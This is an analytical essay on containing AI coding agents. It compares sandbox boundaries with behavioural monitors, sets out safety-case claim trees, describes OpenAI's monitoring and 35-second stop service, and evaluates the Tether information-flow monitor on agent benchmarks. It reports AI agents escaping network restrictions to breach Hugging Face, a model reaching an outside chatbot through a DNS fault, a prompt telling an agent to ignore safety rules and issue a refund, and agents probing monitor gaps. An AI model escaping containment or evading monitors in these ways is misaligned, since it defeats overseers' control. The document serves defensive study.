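| Any request to the tracker's address | Sending data to other servers | Post data under a stranger's account |
| Only requests that use the team's own account | Using a stranger's account | Close or delete the team's tickets |
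| Only reading tickets and commenting on this bug | Closing or deleting tickets | Put customer records or a false claim in a comment |
| The same, but no comment may contain a name or number from the customer records | Copying the records word for word | Post the records in disguise, or a false claim |

Some tools for this already exist. Users of Claude Code's sandbox can customise its proxy to enforce arbitrary rules on outgoing traffic. Claude Code can also mask a credential, so that commands in the sandbox receive a placeholder and the proxy substitutes the real value only in requests to approved hosts. Masking requires an experimental setting that lets the proxy decrypt the traffic. With masking, the agent's code can use an access token but cannot reveal it, though it could still misuse the token at an approved host.

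Google recommends a similar division in the guide to its Agent Development Kit. Generated code runs in gVisor without network access, while a separate gateway checks the model's inputs and outputs against fixed business rules. Help Net Security's *Google's $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* describes an agent that is told to ignore its safety instructions and issue a $10,000 refund. A gateway rule can block the refund, but the sandbox can't, because issuing refunds is the agent's job. Like Brooker's limit on refunds, the rule works because a program can detect the harm by comparing two numbers.

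However, narrower permissions require new code to enforce them, and Anthropic found its problems in new code. Standard components such as hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp proved dependable across the company's products, but its custom proxy did not. An operator who replaces a simple list of hosts with detailed rules about requests relies more on custom code.

Díaz and colleagues go further and propose that an agent's permissions depend on its task, so that an agent asked for creative writing could not delete files. This would remove many permissions that an agent holds but doesn't currently need. But a person or a model must first work out from the user's request what the task requires. If a model does this, the permissions are only as good as its interpretation, even if the kernel enforces them perfectly.

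### Where rules about contents run out

The last row of the table starts to require judgement rather than fixed rules. A program can compare a comment with a list of customer names, but it has more trouble recognising a comment that identifies a customer by her job, her town and the date of her last order. A rule broad enough to catch that comment would have to interpret the text. Like any other monitor, it would sometimes miss a leak or flag a harmless remark, even if the operator ran it inside the proxy and called it a policy.

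More precise rules would not remove the difficulty, because people use coding agents to write code they could not specify beforehand. A correct repair to login code and a harmful one can change the same lines of the same file, through the same system calls and under the same account. They differ in how the program behaves when someone logs in. The operator can protect some of that behaviour with tests the agent can't edit, such as one that checks that a wrong password always fails. Such a test can be enforced as strictly as any file-access rule, but it covers only the behaviour somebody thought to test.

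This matters more the freer the agent's output has to be. If an agent only sorts tickets into four categories, restricting its answers to those categories prevents nearly every harm except a wrong category, and the operator may decide that those errors do too little harm to worry about. The coding agent, however, writes a program that other people will run. Moving it from a container to a virtual machine would make an escape harder but leave the rewritten login check just as dangerous.

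## The case for counting both as layers of one safety argument

A monitor that reads every code change might still miss the rewritten login check. One response is to use both a boundary and a monitor, and to write a safety case with a separate claim for each. Readers can then see what each one contributes and what would show that it had failed. OpenAI has moved towards this position since July 2026, when agents in one of its internal cybersecurity evaluations got past the restrictions on their internet access and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

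### OpenAI's safeguards since August 2026

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published a month after the break-in, describes three safeguards. Monitoring detects worrying behaviour so that people can respond. Alignment work makes harmful or unauthorised actions less likely. Security measures, including isolation, limit what a system can access or affect.

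Before the break-in, OpenAI mainly monitored the runs it thought riskiest and did not cover every run that used tools. Under the August rules, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word). They pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the agent's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

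OpenAI has since revised the scheme. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes four layers of protection whose importance changes over a model's life. During training, when nobody can be sure of the model's alignment, OpenAI relies more on sandboxing and monitoring. Alignment and system-level controls become more important once people use the model for practical work. By then the model has much wider access, including to the internet, Slack and code repositories, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the post.

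The coding agent is at this later stage, so its operator would have to rely on alignment more than OpenAI does in training. But an operator who didn't train the model has little evidence about its alignment. A more cautious safety case would rest on the boundary and the monitor, without assuming that the model has good intentions.

On 29 September, OpenAI proposed guidelines for documenting such safeguards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover alignment training, containment and monitoring during reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks. They don't cover deployment. OpenAI recommends using models from its latest training runs to attack its own sandboxes, and storing agents' transcripts where nobody can alter them. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that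 they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

The guidelines also cover management. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, lists approval by senior leaders, written dissents before a run starts, an account of the remaining risks, and postmortems after incidents. Six weeks later, part of this aspiration had become a requirement. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI now links every research job that involves agents to an approved safety case.

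### A claim tree for the coding agent

Engineers often set out a safety case as a tree, with the main claim at the top and the supporting claims below. Two 2024 papers, *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues) and *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues), did much to bring safety cases to advanced AI. Clymer and colleagues wanted developers to argue that a system was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The coding agent's operator needs a more modest main claim, that the agent will cause no serious unauthorised effect during the deployment.

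The boundary either forbids or permits each effect the agent's code could have. For forbidden effects, the operator has to show that the rules are right and that the boundary enforces them. For permitted effects, the monitor must be able to see what happens and have a known miss rate, and a response must arrive before the harm becomes irreversible.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
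|---|---|---|
| **List:** the rules forbid every serious effect that the job doesn't need | A review of each folder, destination and account against the needs of the job | A serious effect that the job doesn't need and the rules allow, such as an upload to a stranger's account |
| **Enforcement:** the boundary blocks everything the rules forbid | Verification or review of the enforcing code; checks of the running configuration; a test of each prohibition | A single forbidden effect that gets through |
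| **Visibility:** the monitor can see every permitted effect | A comparison of the monitor's log with an independent record of file changes and network requests | A file change or request missing from the log, or contents that the monitor can't read |
| **Miss rate:** the operator knows how often the monitor misses harmful actions of each kind | Harmful actions planted in realistic jobs, with a count of those the monitor catches | A kind of harm that the tests left out, or many more misses in real use than in the tests |
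| **Response:** somebody or something stops the harm in time | Timed drills, from the harmful action to the moment the agent's code stops | A drill or incident in which the response came too late |

Mowshowitz worries that OpenAI's guidelines rely on enumerating risks, since a safety case can't address a risk that nobody thought of. The same worry applies to the list claim. It is less serious if the operator lists what the agent may do and forbids everything else, because the proxy will then block even servers nobody thought of. But the operator still has to foresee how the agent could misuse the tracker, which is on the list.

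Stating the claims separately helps the operator work out what to repair. The Cowork leak disproved the list claim, because the proxy correctly enforced a rule that allowed too much. An incident at OpenAI on 20 September disproved two others. The boundary failed to enforce the rules when a model in training reached an outside chatbot through a fault in the network's DNS settings, which govern how programs look up internet addresses. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. But OpenAI expected the run to stop automatically, and it didn't. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours after the model got out, as NDTV reports in *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model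 Work*. OpenAI needed to fix the network settings and find a more dependable way to stop a run. Better detection would have made little difference.

In that incident the monitor also detected a forbidden effect after the boundary had let it through, a function that isn't included in the tree. An operator could add a claim that the monitor will catch breaches of the boundary, but she would then have to show that whatever broke the boundary wouldn't also disable the monitor.

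### Why the boundary and the monitor need different evidence

The enforcement claim covers every attempt. If the proxy has a gap, an agent that finds it can use it repeatedly, so 99 failed attempts out of 100 don't make the boundary 99% effective. The operator can instead inspect the rules and the mechanisms that apply them, checking that the runtime restricts the agent before its first command, that no network route avoids the proxy, and that the home folder isn't mounted. Each check has a yes-or-no result, and a script can repeat them all whenever the sandbox starts.

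The code underneath is harder to check, especially the Linux kernel, which engineers can't verify nearly as thoroughly as a small proxy. The operator has to rely on the kernel's track record and on installing updates promptly, and an honest safety case would list this as an assumption. Attacking the boundary provides some further evidence. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape their sandboxes or contact agents they should be isolated from. A successful attack disproves the enforcement claim, but Anderson warned that a failed attack is only weak evidence for it.

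Nobody can verify a monitor in this way because there is no exact definition of a harmful bug report or code change to check it against. If somebody could write one, the operator could enforce it as a rule. The alternative is to test the monitor on examples already known to be harmful or harmless and count its mistakes. This supports a claim about the monitor's miss rate, which a single miss doesn't disprove. The claim fails if the examples differ too much from what the agent really does.

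This condition is hard to meet. Anthropic's sample of 52 overeager actions was too small to estimate its classifier's miss rate precisely, and none came from an agent known to be evading detection. The operator of the coding agent would also need separate miss rates for leaks in comments, sabotaged code and false reports, because an average over all three could look good even if the monitor missed nearly every leak.

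Operators can also look for misses in real use. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes how OpenAI sends an AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity that its first detectors have cleared. Each harmful action the reviewer finds suggests about 20 in all the cleared activity. This estimate leaves out any harm the reviewer fails to recognise. It also can't measure the reviewer's misses on frontier training runs and internal coding work, where OpenAI now sends everything straight to the reviewer.

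OpenAI also replayed the recorded activity from the July break-in through its expanded monitoring. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face in the original incident. That is a large improvement in warning time, but OpenAI had expanded the system in response to this incident, and one replay can't establish a miss rate.

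A measured miss rate can also go out of date. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways its pre-deployment tests hadn't captured. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from those failures. The company also finds that more capable models are harder to monitor. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, have therefore proposed judging developers whose models are about to pass a first capability threshold mainly on whether they can monitor those models. If the coding agent's operator switches to a newer model, she should measure the miss rate again. The configuration checks still hold, though the new model may find a gap that the old one didn't.

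### How quickly a response must arrive

OpenAI's August rules aim for an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that the alert is a false alarm, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. The agent might therefore continue for an hour after the system flags the concern.

After the September incident, OpenAI built a central service called Control Room to make the last step faster. A research job needs the service's authorisation each time it requests output from a model. Once someone orders a stop, the job is cut off from model output within 35 seconds. If the service fails, no job gets any output. The 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem and decide to intervene. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the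 process around the model may keep running. In the coding example, a build script that had already started could carry on without the model, so the operator would have to stop the sandbox as well. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results for Control Room and no count of stops caused by false alarms.

Whether an hour is too long depends on the effect. A review the next day is soon enough for the rewritten login check, provided that nobody can release the change first. But a stranger could copy customer records from a public ticket within minutes, and deleting the comment wouldn't remove the copy, so the monitor has to approve a comment's text before the proxy sends it. The operator therefore has to argue the response claim separately for each kind of permitted effect, rather than rely on one average response time.

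### The objection from safety engineers

Assurance engineers work out how to justify confidence in dangerous systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), assurance researchers at the University of York, argue that AI developers have borrowed the form of the safety case without enough of the method. Early papers on AI safety cases justify using them by pointing to industries such as Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced them in 1965. Feakins and colleagues reply that this record is a reason to adopt safety cases only if developers also adopt the techniques behind it.

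Feakins and colleagues mainly object that work on AI safety cases starts too late. Engineers make aircraft safe by reducing danger throughout the design, and tests are only one part of the argument that the aircraft are safe to fly. Many AI safety cases take a finished model and argue that it is safe because tests found nothing dangerous. Feakins and colleagues also criticise a published template that gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, but no argument for why that evidence is enough. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case merely confirms a decision that people have already made.

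The top goal in their own example is that an AI system does not lead to catastrophe. Below it are two hazardous events: deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' aims, and a model's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each event, the argument covers controls during development, at deployment and afterwards, with evidence for each.

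By these standards, the coding agent's claim tree has a gap, because the top claim doesn't follow from the miss-rate claim. The miss-rate claim requires only that the operator know the rate, so it would be true even of a monitor known to miss 60% of harmful actions. The tree also needs a claim that the rate is low enough, given how often the agent is likely to attempt harm and how much damage one missed action could do.

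The tree also begins with controls, whereas safety engineers first try to eliminate the hazard. The operator could replace the customer records in the workspace with invented ones. The agent would then have no real records to leak, so neither the boundary nor the monitor would have to prevent a leak. This is probably the easiest improvement available, but someone who began with the table might never think of it.

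Another weakness is that the top claim leaves "serious" undefined. Clymer and colleagues set their threshold for catastrophe at billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths, and Feakins and colleagues ask whether a known fault becomes a hazard only when it can do that much harm, and who decides. A leak of three customers' records falls far below that threshold, but those customers would reasonably call it serious. The operator should define the term before deployment, preferably with advice from someone who represents the customers.

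Whatever the operator does, some risk will remain, such as a leak disguised in an ordinary comment. Assurance practice requires a named person to decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it. In Britain, the usual standard is to keep reducing a risk until the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The operator must also keep the case up to date. If the tracker gains a feature that sends email, she must review the list again, check that the monitor can see the emails, and measure how many harmful ones it misses.

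OpenAI's guidelines include several of these practices, such as the account of remaining risks. But they cover only one stage of training, and Feakins and colleagues had already objected to separate safety cases for separate stages, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. The November account partly answers this objection, since it covers the process from research to public release and requires a safety review before a model advances. The rule that every research job must have an approved safety case is weaker evidence of good method, because a company can approve a poor safety case.

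Feakins and colleagues discuss a criticism of safety cases by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He thinks that writing them makes people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence about risk. An operator who wants to deploy the agent and also writes the case for doing so faces this danger. She can reduce it by writing down which findings would defeat the case before she collects any evidence, and by paying somebody else to look for them.

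Feakins and colleagues don't say how low a monitor's miss rate would have to be. They accept qualitative arguments and expect many of their field's quantitative methods to struggle with systems as unpredictable as advanced AI. Under their method, the operator would have to work out a tolerable rate herself, justify it, and name the person who accepts it.

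## How much of an agent's behaviour reduces to a short list of observable effects

An operator who has to justify how much harm the monitor may miss would rather give it less to judge. Fixed rules could catch some of the harm that an agent does through permitted actions. For example, an agent might copy private data from one file to another and then send it to an outside server, and every step involves system calls. If a program can reliably recognise this pattern, the operator can forbid it and reserve the monitor for harm that depends on what the agent writes.

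*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, November 2026) describes a system for coding agents that works this way. The researchers, mainly at Google and Google DeepMind, believe it is the first formal runtime monitor (one that applies exact rules to a running program) tested on realistic coding-agent benchmarks.

### From a shell command to eleven abstract actions

Tether handles each command that the agent proposes in five steps:

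1. It runs the command in a disposable layer on top of the file system. The command can read the machine's real files, but its own changes go into a scratch folder.
2. A tracer records the system calls that the command and its child processes make.
3. A local proxy holds each outgoing network request and records its destination and, where it can, its contents.
4. A component called Isolate translates the record into a sequence of abstract actions, such as "copy this file to that one".
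5. A policy engine checks the actions. If it allows all of them, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

The disposable layer builds on a tool from *Controlling Opaque-Component Effects with Semisolates and Try* (Lamprou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The tool is designed for software whose inner workings its users can't see. With the layer, Tether can run the build script in the missing-library example, detect which files the script changes, and still reject those changes.

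Network requests are harder to postpone, because the script may need the server's reply to continue. The policy engine therefore checks everything the command has done so far, and the proxy forwards or drops the request. If the command breaks a rule later, Tether can discard its file changes but can't recall a request already sent.

The eleven abstract actions are reading, writing, creating, deleting, copying and combining files; sending data to a server; uploading a file; receiving data; downloading data into a file; and gaining extra privileges. To choose between them, Isolate keeps a list of the files that each process has read. If a process writes to a file after reading one other file, Isolate reports a copy. If the process has read several, Isolate reports a combination, and if it has read none, Isolate reports a plain write. If the process prints to the terminal, Isolate reports that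 the agent has read every file on the list, because the agent will see the output. A single rule can cover a copy command, a Python script and a chain of small programs, because all three can produce the same abstract action.

Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-Warden* that any program's changes to a system come down to six operations: starting a program, creating a process, ending one, reading, writing and renaming. Their tool marks the processes and ordinary files that an agent has influenced, but it doesn't track network connections. When a marked child process ends, the tool also marks its parent, even if no data passed between them, so that it doesn't lose track of short-lived helpers. Marks that spread this easily can help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but a rule that blocked uploads based on them would stop many harmless ones.

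### The same upload, allowed and then denied

Sistla and colleagues illustrate Tether with an agent that may read a company's inventory for local checks and send a status report to GitHub, but must not send the inventory there. The operator labels the inventory "Sensitive" and everything else "Public".

| Step | Abstract action | Report's label before the step | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Upload the report | Public | Allow |
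| 2 | Copy the inventory into the report | Public | Allow, and relabel the report "Sensitive" |
| 3 | Upload the report again | Sensitive | Deny |

The agent issues the same command in steps 1 and 3, so a rule that checks only the command, the file's name or the destination has to treat them alike. Tether can tell them apart because it records where the report's contents may have come from.

Security researchers call this information-flow control. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) connects it to Dorothy Denning's 1976 work and notes that several recent defences for agents, including CaMeL and Fides, use the same principle. These defences track values passed between an agent's tools, whereas Tether tracks files and network connections, so it can also follow data through a script that isn't mentioned in any tool description.

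The rules for updating labels are short. C is the label of the agent's context, which is everything the model may have seen, and L(f) is the label of file f. When labels lie on a single scale of secrecy, the "max" of two labels is the more restrictive one.

- **Read f:** C becomes max(C, L(f)).
- **Copy f to g:** L(g) becomes max(L(f), the label of g's folder), and C stays the same.
- **Upload f:** no label changes, but the policy first checks that max(C, L(f)) is no higher than the destination may receive.

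In the example, GitHub may receive only public data. At step 1, C and L(report) are both Public, so their maximum is Public and Tether allows the upload. Step 2 sets L(report) to max(Sensitive, Public), which is Sensitive. The maximum at step 3 is therefore Sensitive, and Tether denies the upload. Tether would also deny it if the agent had first copied the inventory through several temporary files, because each copy inherits the label. If the agent later overwrote the report with a public template, the report would become Public again.

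The full system uses four levels of secrecy and a second scale for whether data comes from a trusted source. It compares labels on each scale separately. The trust scale lets an operator keep downloaded material out of protected files.

A monitor can also try to trace the inventory by searching a log of past actions. Dogwood, a policy language from Amazon Web Services that Brooker helped to design, works this way. Its rules have no general way to follow a chain of copies, so the operator has to write a pattern for each possible chain. With m kinds of copying action and chains of up to k steps, that takes

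m + m² + … + m^k

patterns. Three kinds of action and four steps already require 120, and none of these would match a chain of five steps. A simpler Dogwood rule could forbid the agent to upload any file written after it read the inventory, but that would also block a status report copied from a public template. Tether needs one rule and still allows the harmless report.

Labels on files help less once the data reaches the model. If the coding agent's tests read customer records labelled "Sensitive" and print results, Isolate has to treat the output as possibly containing customer data, so the agent's context becomes Sensitive too. The agent then can't comment on the bug unless the operator lets the tracker receive sensitive data, but then the rule no longer keeps the records out of comments.

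None of Tether's eleven actions lowers the context's label. Sistla and colleagues say they could easily add one that does, called declassification, but their benchmark policy didn't need it. Somebody would still have to decide whether a particular comment is safe to declassify, and the operator needed a monitor to make that judgement.

### Results on two benchmarks

Sistla and colleagues tested Tether by replaying recorded runs from two collections of Linux tasks. MonitoringBenchHonest has 88 system-administration tasks, and LinuxArena has more than 340 software-engineering tasks. The agent did only its assigned task in the harmless runs, and also pursued a harmful side task in the attack runs.

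For comparison, the team gave the same runs to the classifier from Claude Code's auto mode, using Claude Sonnet 5. They ran it once with its default rules and once with Tether's policy written into its instructions.

| Runs | Monitor | Attack runs blocked | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MonitoringBenchHonest | Tether | 199 of 199 (100%) | 5 of 218 (2.3%) |
| | Classifier, default rules | 173 of 199 (86.9%) | 77 of 218 (35.3%) |
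| | Classifier, given the policy | 164 of 199 (82.4%) | 32 of 218 (14.7%) |
| LinuxArena | Tether | 145 of 145 (100%) | 69 of 1,372 (5.0%) |
| | Classifier, default rules | 142 of 145 (97.9%) | 78 of 1,372 (5.7%) |
| | Classifier, given the policy | 143 of 145 (98.6%) | 23 of 1,372 (1.7%) |
| Both | Tether | 344 of 344 (100%) | 74 of 1,590 (4.7%) |
| | Classifier, default rules | 315 of 344 (91.6%) | 155 of 1,590 (9.7%) |
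| | Classifier, given the policy | 307 of 344 (89.2%) | 55 of 1,590 (3.5%) |

Tether missed no attacks in this set, but it didn't always raise fewer false alarms than the classifier. On LinuxArena, which supplied 86% of the harmless runs, the classifier with the policy flagged only a third as many harmless runs as Tether did, but it missed two of 145 attacks. On MonitoringBenchHonest, Tether missed far fewer attacks and raised far fewer false alarms.

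The classifier missed some attacks because it judges the command line, which may not show what a script will do. Given the policy, it raised fewer false alarms but missed eight more attacks overall, because it applied the list of approved destinations inconsistently. It could also give different verdicts on the same run. Tether's decisions follow fixed rules, so when an attack gets past it, engineers can look for the rule or translation step that failed and fix it.

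Whether all 74 flagged runs count as mistakes depends on the operator. In 50 of them, the agent edited a protected system file without being asked to, sometimes while installing a package. In seven, it contacted a server that the task hadn't declared. Sistla and colleagues defend these 57 denials as correct and suggest that Tether could ask the user instead. In the other 17, a command opened a confidential file that the agent had no apparent interest in. Counting only these 17 as mistakes would cut the false-positive rate to 1.1%, but an operator whose installation failed might still call the denial a false alarm.

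### How the researchers chose the runs

The perfect score depends heavily on which runs Sistla and colleagues counted. They left out runs that they couldn't replay from beginning to end and runs that needed outside services they couldn't imitate. From the rest, they kept only those in which every action ran in the foreground, left a trace they could capture, and had a meaning that Tether already modelled. They also treated attacks as out of scope if they broke no rule about system-level effects, which could include a malicious edit to a permitted file. This selection explains some of the 100%, but the result still shows that Isolate recognised the relevant effects in 344 varied recordings, and that one set of rules could block them while letting most ordinary work through.

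The selection also makes the comparison less fair to the classifier. A classifier can in principle recognise a malicious code change, but it got no credit for that because the test excluded attacks that only a reader of the code would notice.

A language model proposed the policy's rules, the team tried them on benchmark traces, and the model revised them until they stopped blocking too much harmless work. Sistla and colleagues don't describe holding back any runs for a final test, so the 4.7% is probably lower than an operator would see on unfamiliar work. The researchers did avoid one source of bias by setting each task's labels and approved destinations from the description of the ordinary task, without using the harmful one.

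Even if the 344 attacks were a random sample, zero misses would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 0.9%, at 95% confidence. They were not a random sample. For example, the 199 attacks on MonitoringBenchHonest all come from four harmful side tasks, so they provide less evidence than 199 independent attacks would.

Outside this set, Sistla and colleagues found that 28.2% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 22.1% on LinuxArena needed a model to inspect contents. They give no counts, and it is unclear which runs the percentages are based on. They say the analysis covers the "remaining" replayable runs, which suggests that the percentages are shares of the runs left over after the main test. If so, a model had to inspect contents in a smaller share of all the replayable runs. But they then call the figures shares of the benchmarks' trajectories, which could mean every replayable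 run. The percentages also don't separate attacks from harmless runs, so an operator can't use them to work out what share of attacks a classifier would have to catch.

### Background processes and databases

Many of the other excluded runs involved background processes or databases. Tether's tracer stops when the foreground command ends, so it can't follow a web server that the agent starts and leaves running. Tether can pause such a process at the end of the command, then either resume it untraced or terminate it.

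The tracer can detect when a program connects to a database or opens its storage file, but not which rows the program requests. If a database contains both product descriptions and customer addresses, a single label for the whole file would treat queries for either the same way. The researchers suggest translating queries into additional abstract actions, so that labels could apply to parts of a table.

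For now, Tether can forbid background processes and database access altogether. Under these rules, it could intercept another 36.3% of runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 71.5% on LinuxArena, meaning only that it could detect the operation and either block it or ask the user. It doesn't distinguish harmful queries from ordinary ones, and the 4.7% false-positive rate doesn't apply to these rules. A coding agent whose test suite needs a database would have to ask for permission often, and permission prompts have worked poorly in the past.

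If both pairs of percentages refer to all the replayable runs, at most 35.5% of the runs on MonitoringBenchHonest and 6.4% on LinuxArena were in scope for the main test. If they refer only to the leftover runs, they describe runs that the paper doesn't explain. Either way, the LinuxArena results suggest that work on live services uses background processes and databases often enough that an operator needs a way to follow them.

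### Counting the rules that projects write

Another way to estimate how much a short list of effects can cover is to look at what people want their agents to do or avoid. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ActPlane*, studied instruction files for coding agents in 64 popular software projects. They extracted 2,116 statements with the help of language models and classified 1,361 as policies, which are statements that require, forbid or set conditions on an agent's actions. Human reviewers checked a sample of 100 statements. The researchers then sorted the policies by what a program would need to observe to enforce them.

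| What enforcement needs | Share of policies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One operating-system event | 29% | Never push to the main branch directly |
| Several events and their order, or the path data takes | 16% | Run the full test suite before committing |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one way of declaring variables over another |
| The meaning of what the agent says or how it reasons | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |

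Operating-system events were enough to check 607 policies, or about 45%. Fixed rules could check some of the 38% that need file contents, since software for checking programming style already exists. The study counted each policy once, however minor, and most instruction files deal with good workmanship rather than serious harm, so the 45% doesn't measure how much harm an operator could prevent. It does suggest that a monitor limited to operating-system events would leave more than half of developers' policies unchecked.

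Even when a policy concerns observable events, a program often needs more information to enforce it. To enforce "Run the full test suite before committing", for example, it must be told which command runs the tests. Among the 1,127 policies that did not depend purely on meaning, only 26.4% specified everything a program would need. Another 64.2% required knowledge of the project, and 9.4% required knowledge of the current task. Tether's benchmark policy also needed added information, because its shared rules relied on labels and approved destinations that the researchers set for each task.

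Zheng and colleagues' system, ActPlane, has the agent translate such instructions into rules, which the kernel then enforces. A coding agent produced rules that compiled for all 607 policies, but some of the rules were wrong. In a test on 38 of the policies, ActPlane detected 77.2% of 114 violations. It missed some because rules were too narrow, while rules that were too broad caused 17 of the 18 false alarms. After the agent saw what it had missed and revised its rules once, detection rose to 94.7%, but this was measured on the same violations.

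An operator who distrusts the agent shouldn't let it write its own restrictions. ActPlane therefore loads a higher authority's rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add to them but can't weaken them. On a separate safety benchmark of 361 personal-assistant tasks, rules that an agent had written beforehand prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without them. Many of the remaining errors in such a system probably come from translating instructions into rules, a step that kernel enforcement doesn't check.

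### Why system calls do not show where data went

Suppose two scripts each open and read all the customer records, then write 100 bytes to a summary file. One writes a customer's name and address, while the other ignores the records and writes a fixed message. Both make the same sequence of system calls on the same files. Any processing of the records happened in the scripts' own memory and required no system calls.

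A tracer could compare the bytes that went in with the bytes that came out, which would reveal a word-for-word copy but not a summary or a coded version. To decide in every case whether the output depends on the input, Isolate would need an algorithm that can determine what any program computes, and no such algorithm exists.

Isolate assumes that anything a process writes after reading a file may contain data from that file. This catches every transfer between files that Tether tracks, but it also causes false alarms. If an agent searches every folder on the machine for a single line in a public file, the search opens each file it is allowed to read, including secret ones, and Tether then treats the agent as having read the secrets. The unintended reads in 17 harmless runs came from commands like this, and the researchers consider the problem a fundamental limit of monitoring by system call.

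Better engineering can reduce the number of false positives. Isolate already ignores the standard system files that every program reads at startup, as long as they haven't been modified. It also distinguishes copying a file from displaying it, so copying doesn't raise the label of the agent's whole context. ActPlane's labels only accumulate, which can leave a long session too restricted to do useful work. Its remedy is to start a new subprocess without the old labels. Even a small false-positive rate matters in ordinary use, because attacks are rare and most blocked runs will therefore be harmless.

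### Which policies a runtime monitor can enforce

The difficulty is older than AI agents and doesn't come only from poor tracing. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, asked what a mechanism can enforce if it watches a program's steps and stops the program when it is about to break a policy. He showed that the policy has to meet three conditions:

- The monitor can judge each run by itself. The whole system complies exactly when every run s passes some test p(s).
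- Later steps can't repair a violation. If a partial run t fails the test, then every continuation of t fails it too.
- A violation shows up in finite time. If a run fails the test, some finite beginning of that run already fails it.

In computer science, a safety property is a policy that some specified bad thing never happens, such as "the agent never opens the credentials file." The policy "the agent eventually answers every ticket" is not a safety property, because an agent that hasn't answered a ticket may still do so later, so a monitor can never detect a violation.

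A ban on information flow fails the first condition. Suppose one script always posts "tests passed" to the tracker, and another posts it only if a certain customer appears in the records. Only the second script's message reveals that she is there, but a monitor that sees one run of each may see the same steps and the same message. The scripts differ in what they would post if she were missing from the records, and the monitor has no such run to observe.

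Schneider concluded that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter policy. His example forbids a program to send any message after it has read any file, so the monitor needs to record only whether the program has read a file. This stops the program from sending what it read, but it also blocks every harmless message afterwards. Tether's labels make this kind of policy less strict because they record which file the program read and where the data may have gone. Some false alarms will remain as long as the monitor blocks more than the operator wants to forbid.

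The finer rules don't exclude every leak either. Sistla and colleagues concede that Tether can't rule out implicit flows, in which a program reveals information through the choices it makes rather than the data it copies. For instance, a program can convey information by not acting, and a trace has no entry for an action that didn't happen.

### What the monitor must see and control

Schneider added that a rule against sending works only if its author has identified every way to send. In Tether, Isolate is mainly responsible for identifying them. The researchers used Lean, a programming language that can check mathematical proofs, to prove seven guarantees about their 24-rule policy, including that secret data never leaves the local machine. The proofs hold for abstract action sequences of any length, but they assume that Isolate has reported the actions correctly. If Isolate misses a copy,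 the policy engine will apply its rules to the wrong label.

The researchers therefore tested Isolate separately. They generated chains of file operations with known results, carried out each chain in many ways, and checked that Tether reached the same decision every time. They also had an AI agent try to get past the monitor in ten tasks. Its success rate fell from 40% to zero over three versions, as the researchers fixed the gaps the tests exposed. A second model discarded any attempt that used actions outside Tether's scope, so the zero doesn't include those attempts.

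Isolate also depends on the kernel, the tracer, the disposable file layer and the proxy. Sistla and colleagues assume that these are sound, and they don't consider attacks on the kernel or escapes from the sandbox. Linux also has ways to move data that bypass the usual read and write calls. Tether blocks the ones the researchers identified, so programs that need them won't run. The prototype decrypts secure web traffic only for the imitation servers in its tests. To inspect requests to a real tracker, an operator would have to add a proxy that can decrypt them.

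The tracer also slowed the experiments, although the researchers don't report by how much. Faster methods exist. ActPlane, which runs its checks inside the kernel, added 1.9% to the time taken to replay an agent session and up to 8.4% to the time taken to build the Linux kernel. Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5%. These figures exclude the time spent staging a command's changes and deciding whether to keep them.

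Staging is worth some overhead because a monitor can enforce a rule only against actions it can prevent. Schneider noted that no monitor can guarantee a response within a given number of seconds, since it can't stop time from passing. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, generalises this point by distinguishing actions that a monitor controls from actions that it can only observe. If a tracer only records a deletion, the operator has to restore the file. Tether's disposable layer makes the deletion controllable, because the real file stays unchanged until the policy engine approves. Tether loses this control over any process it allows to continue in the background.

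Tether would still allow the rewritten login check, which involves no sensitive data and changes only a file the agent may edit. Schneider's result doesn't rule out stopping such an edit, since it happens at a definite step. But his method requires a test that a program can compute, and nobody has an exact test for whether a change to login code is harmful.

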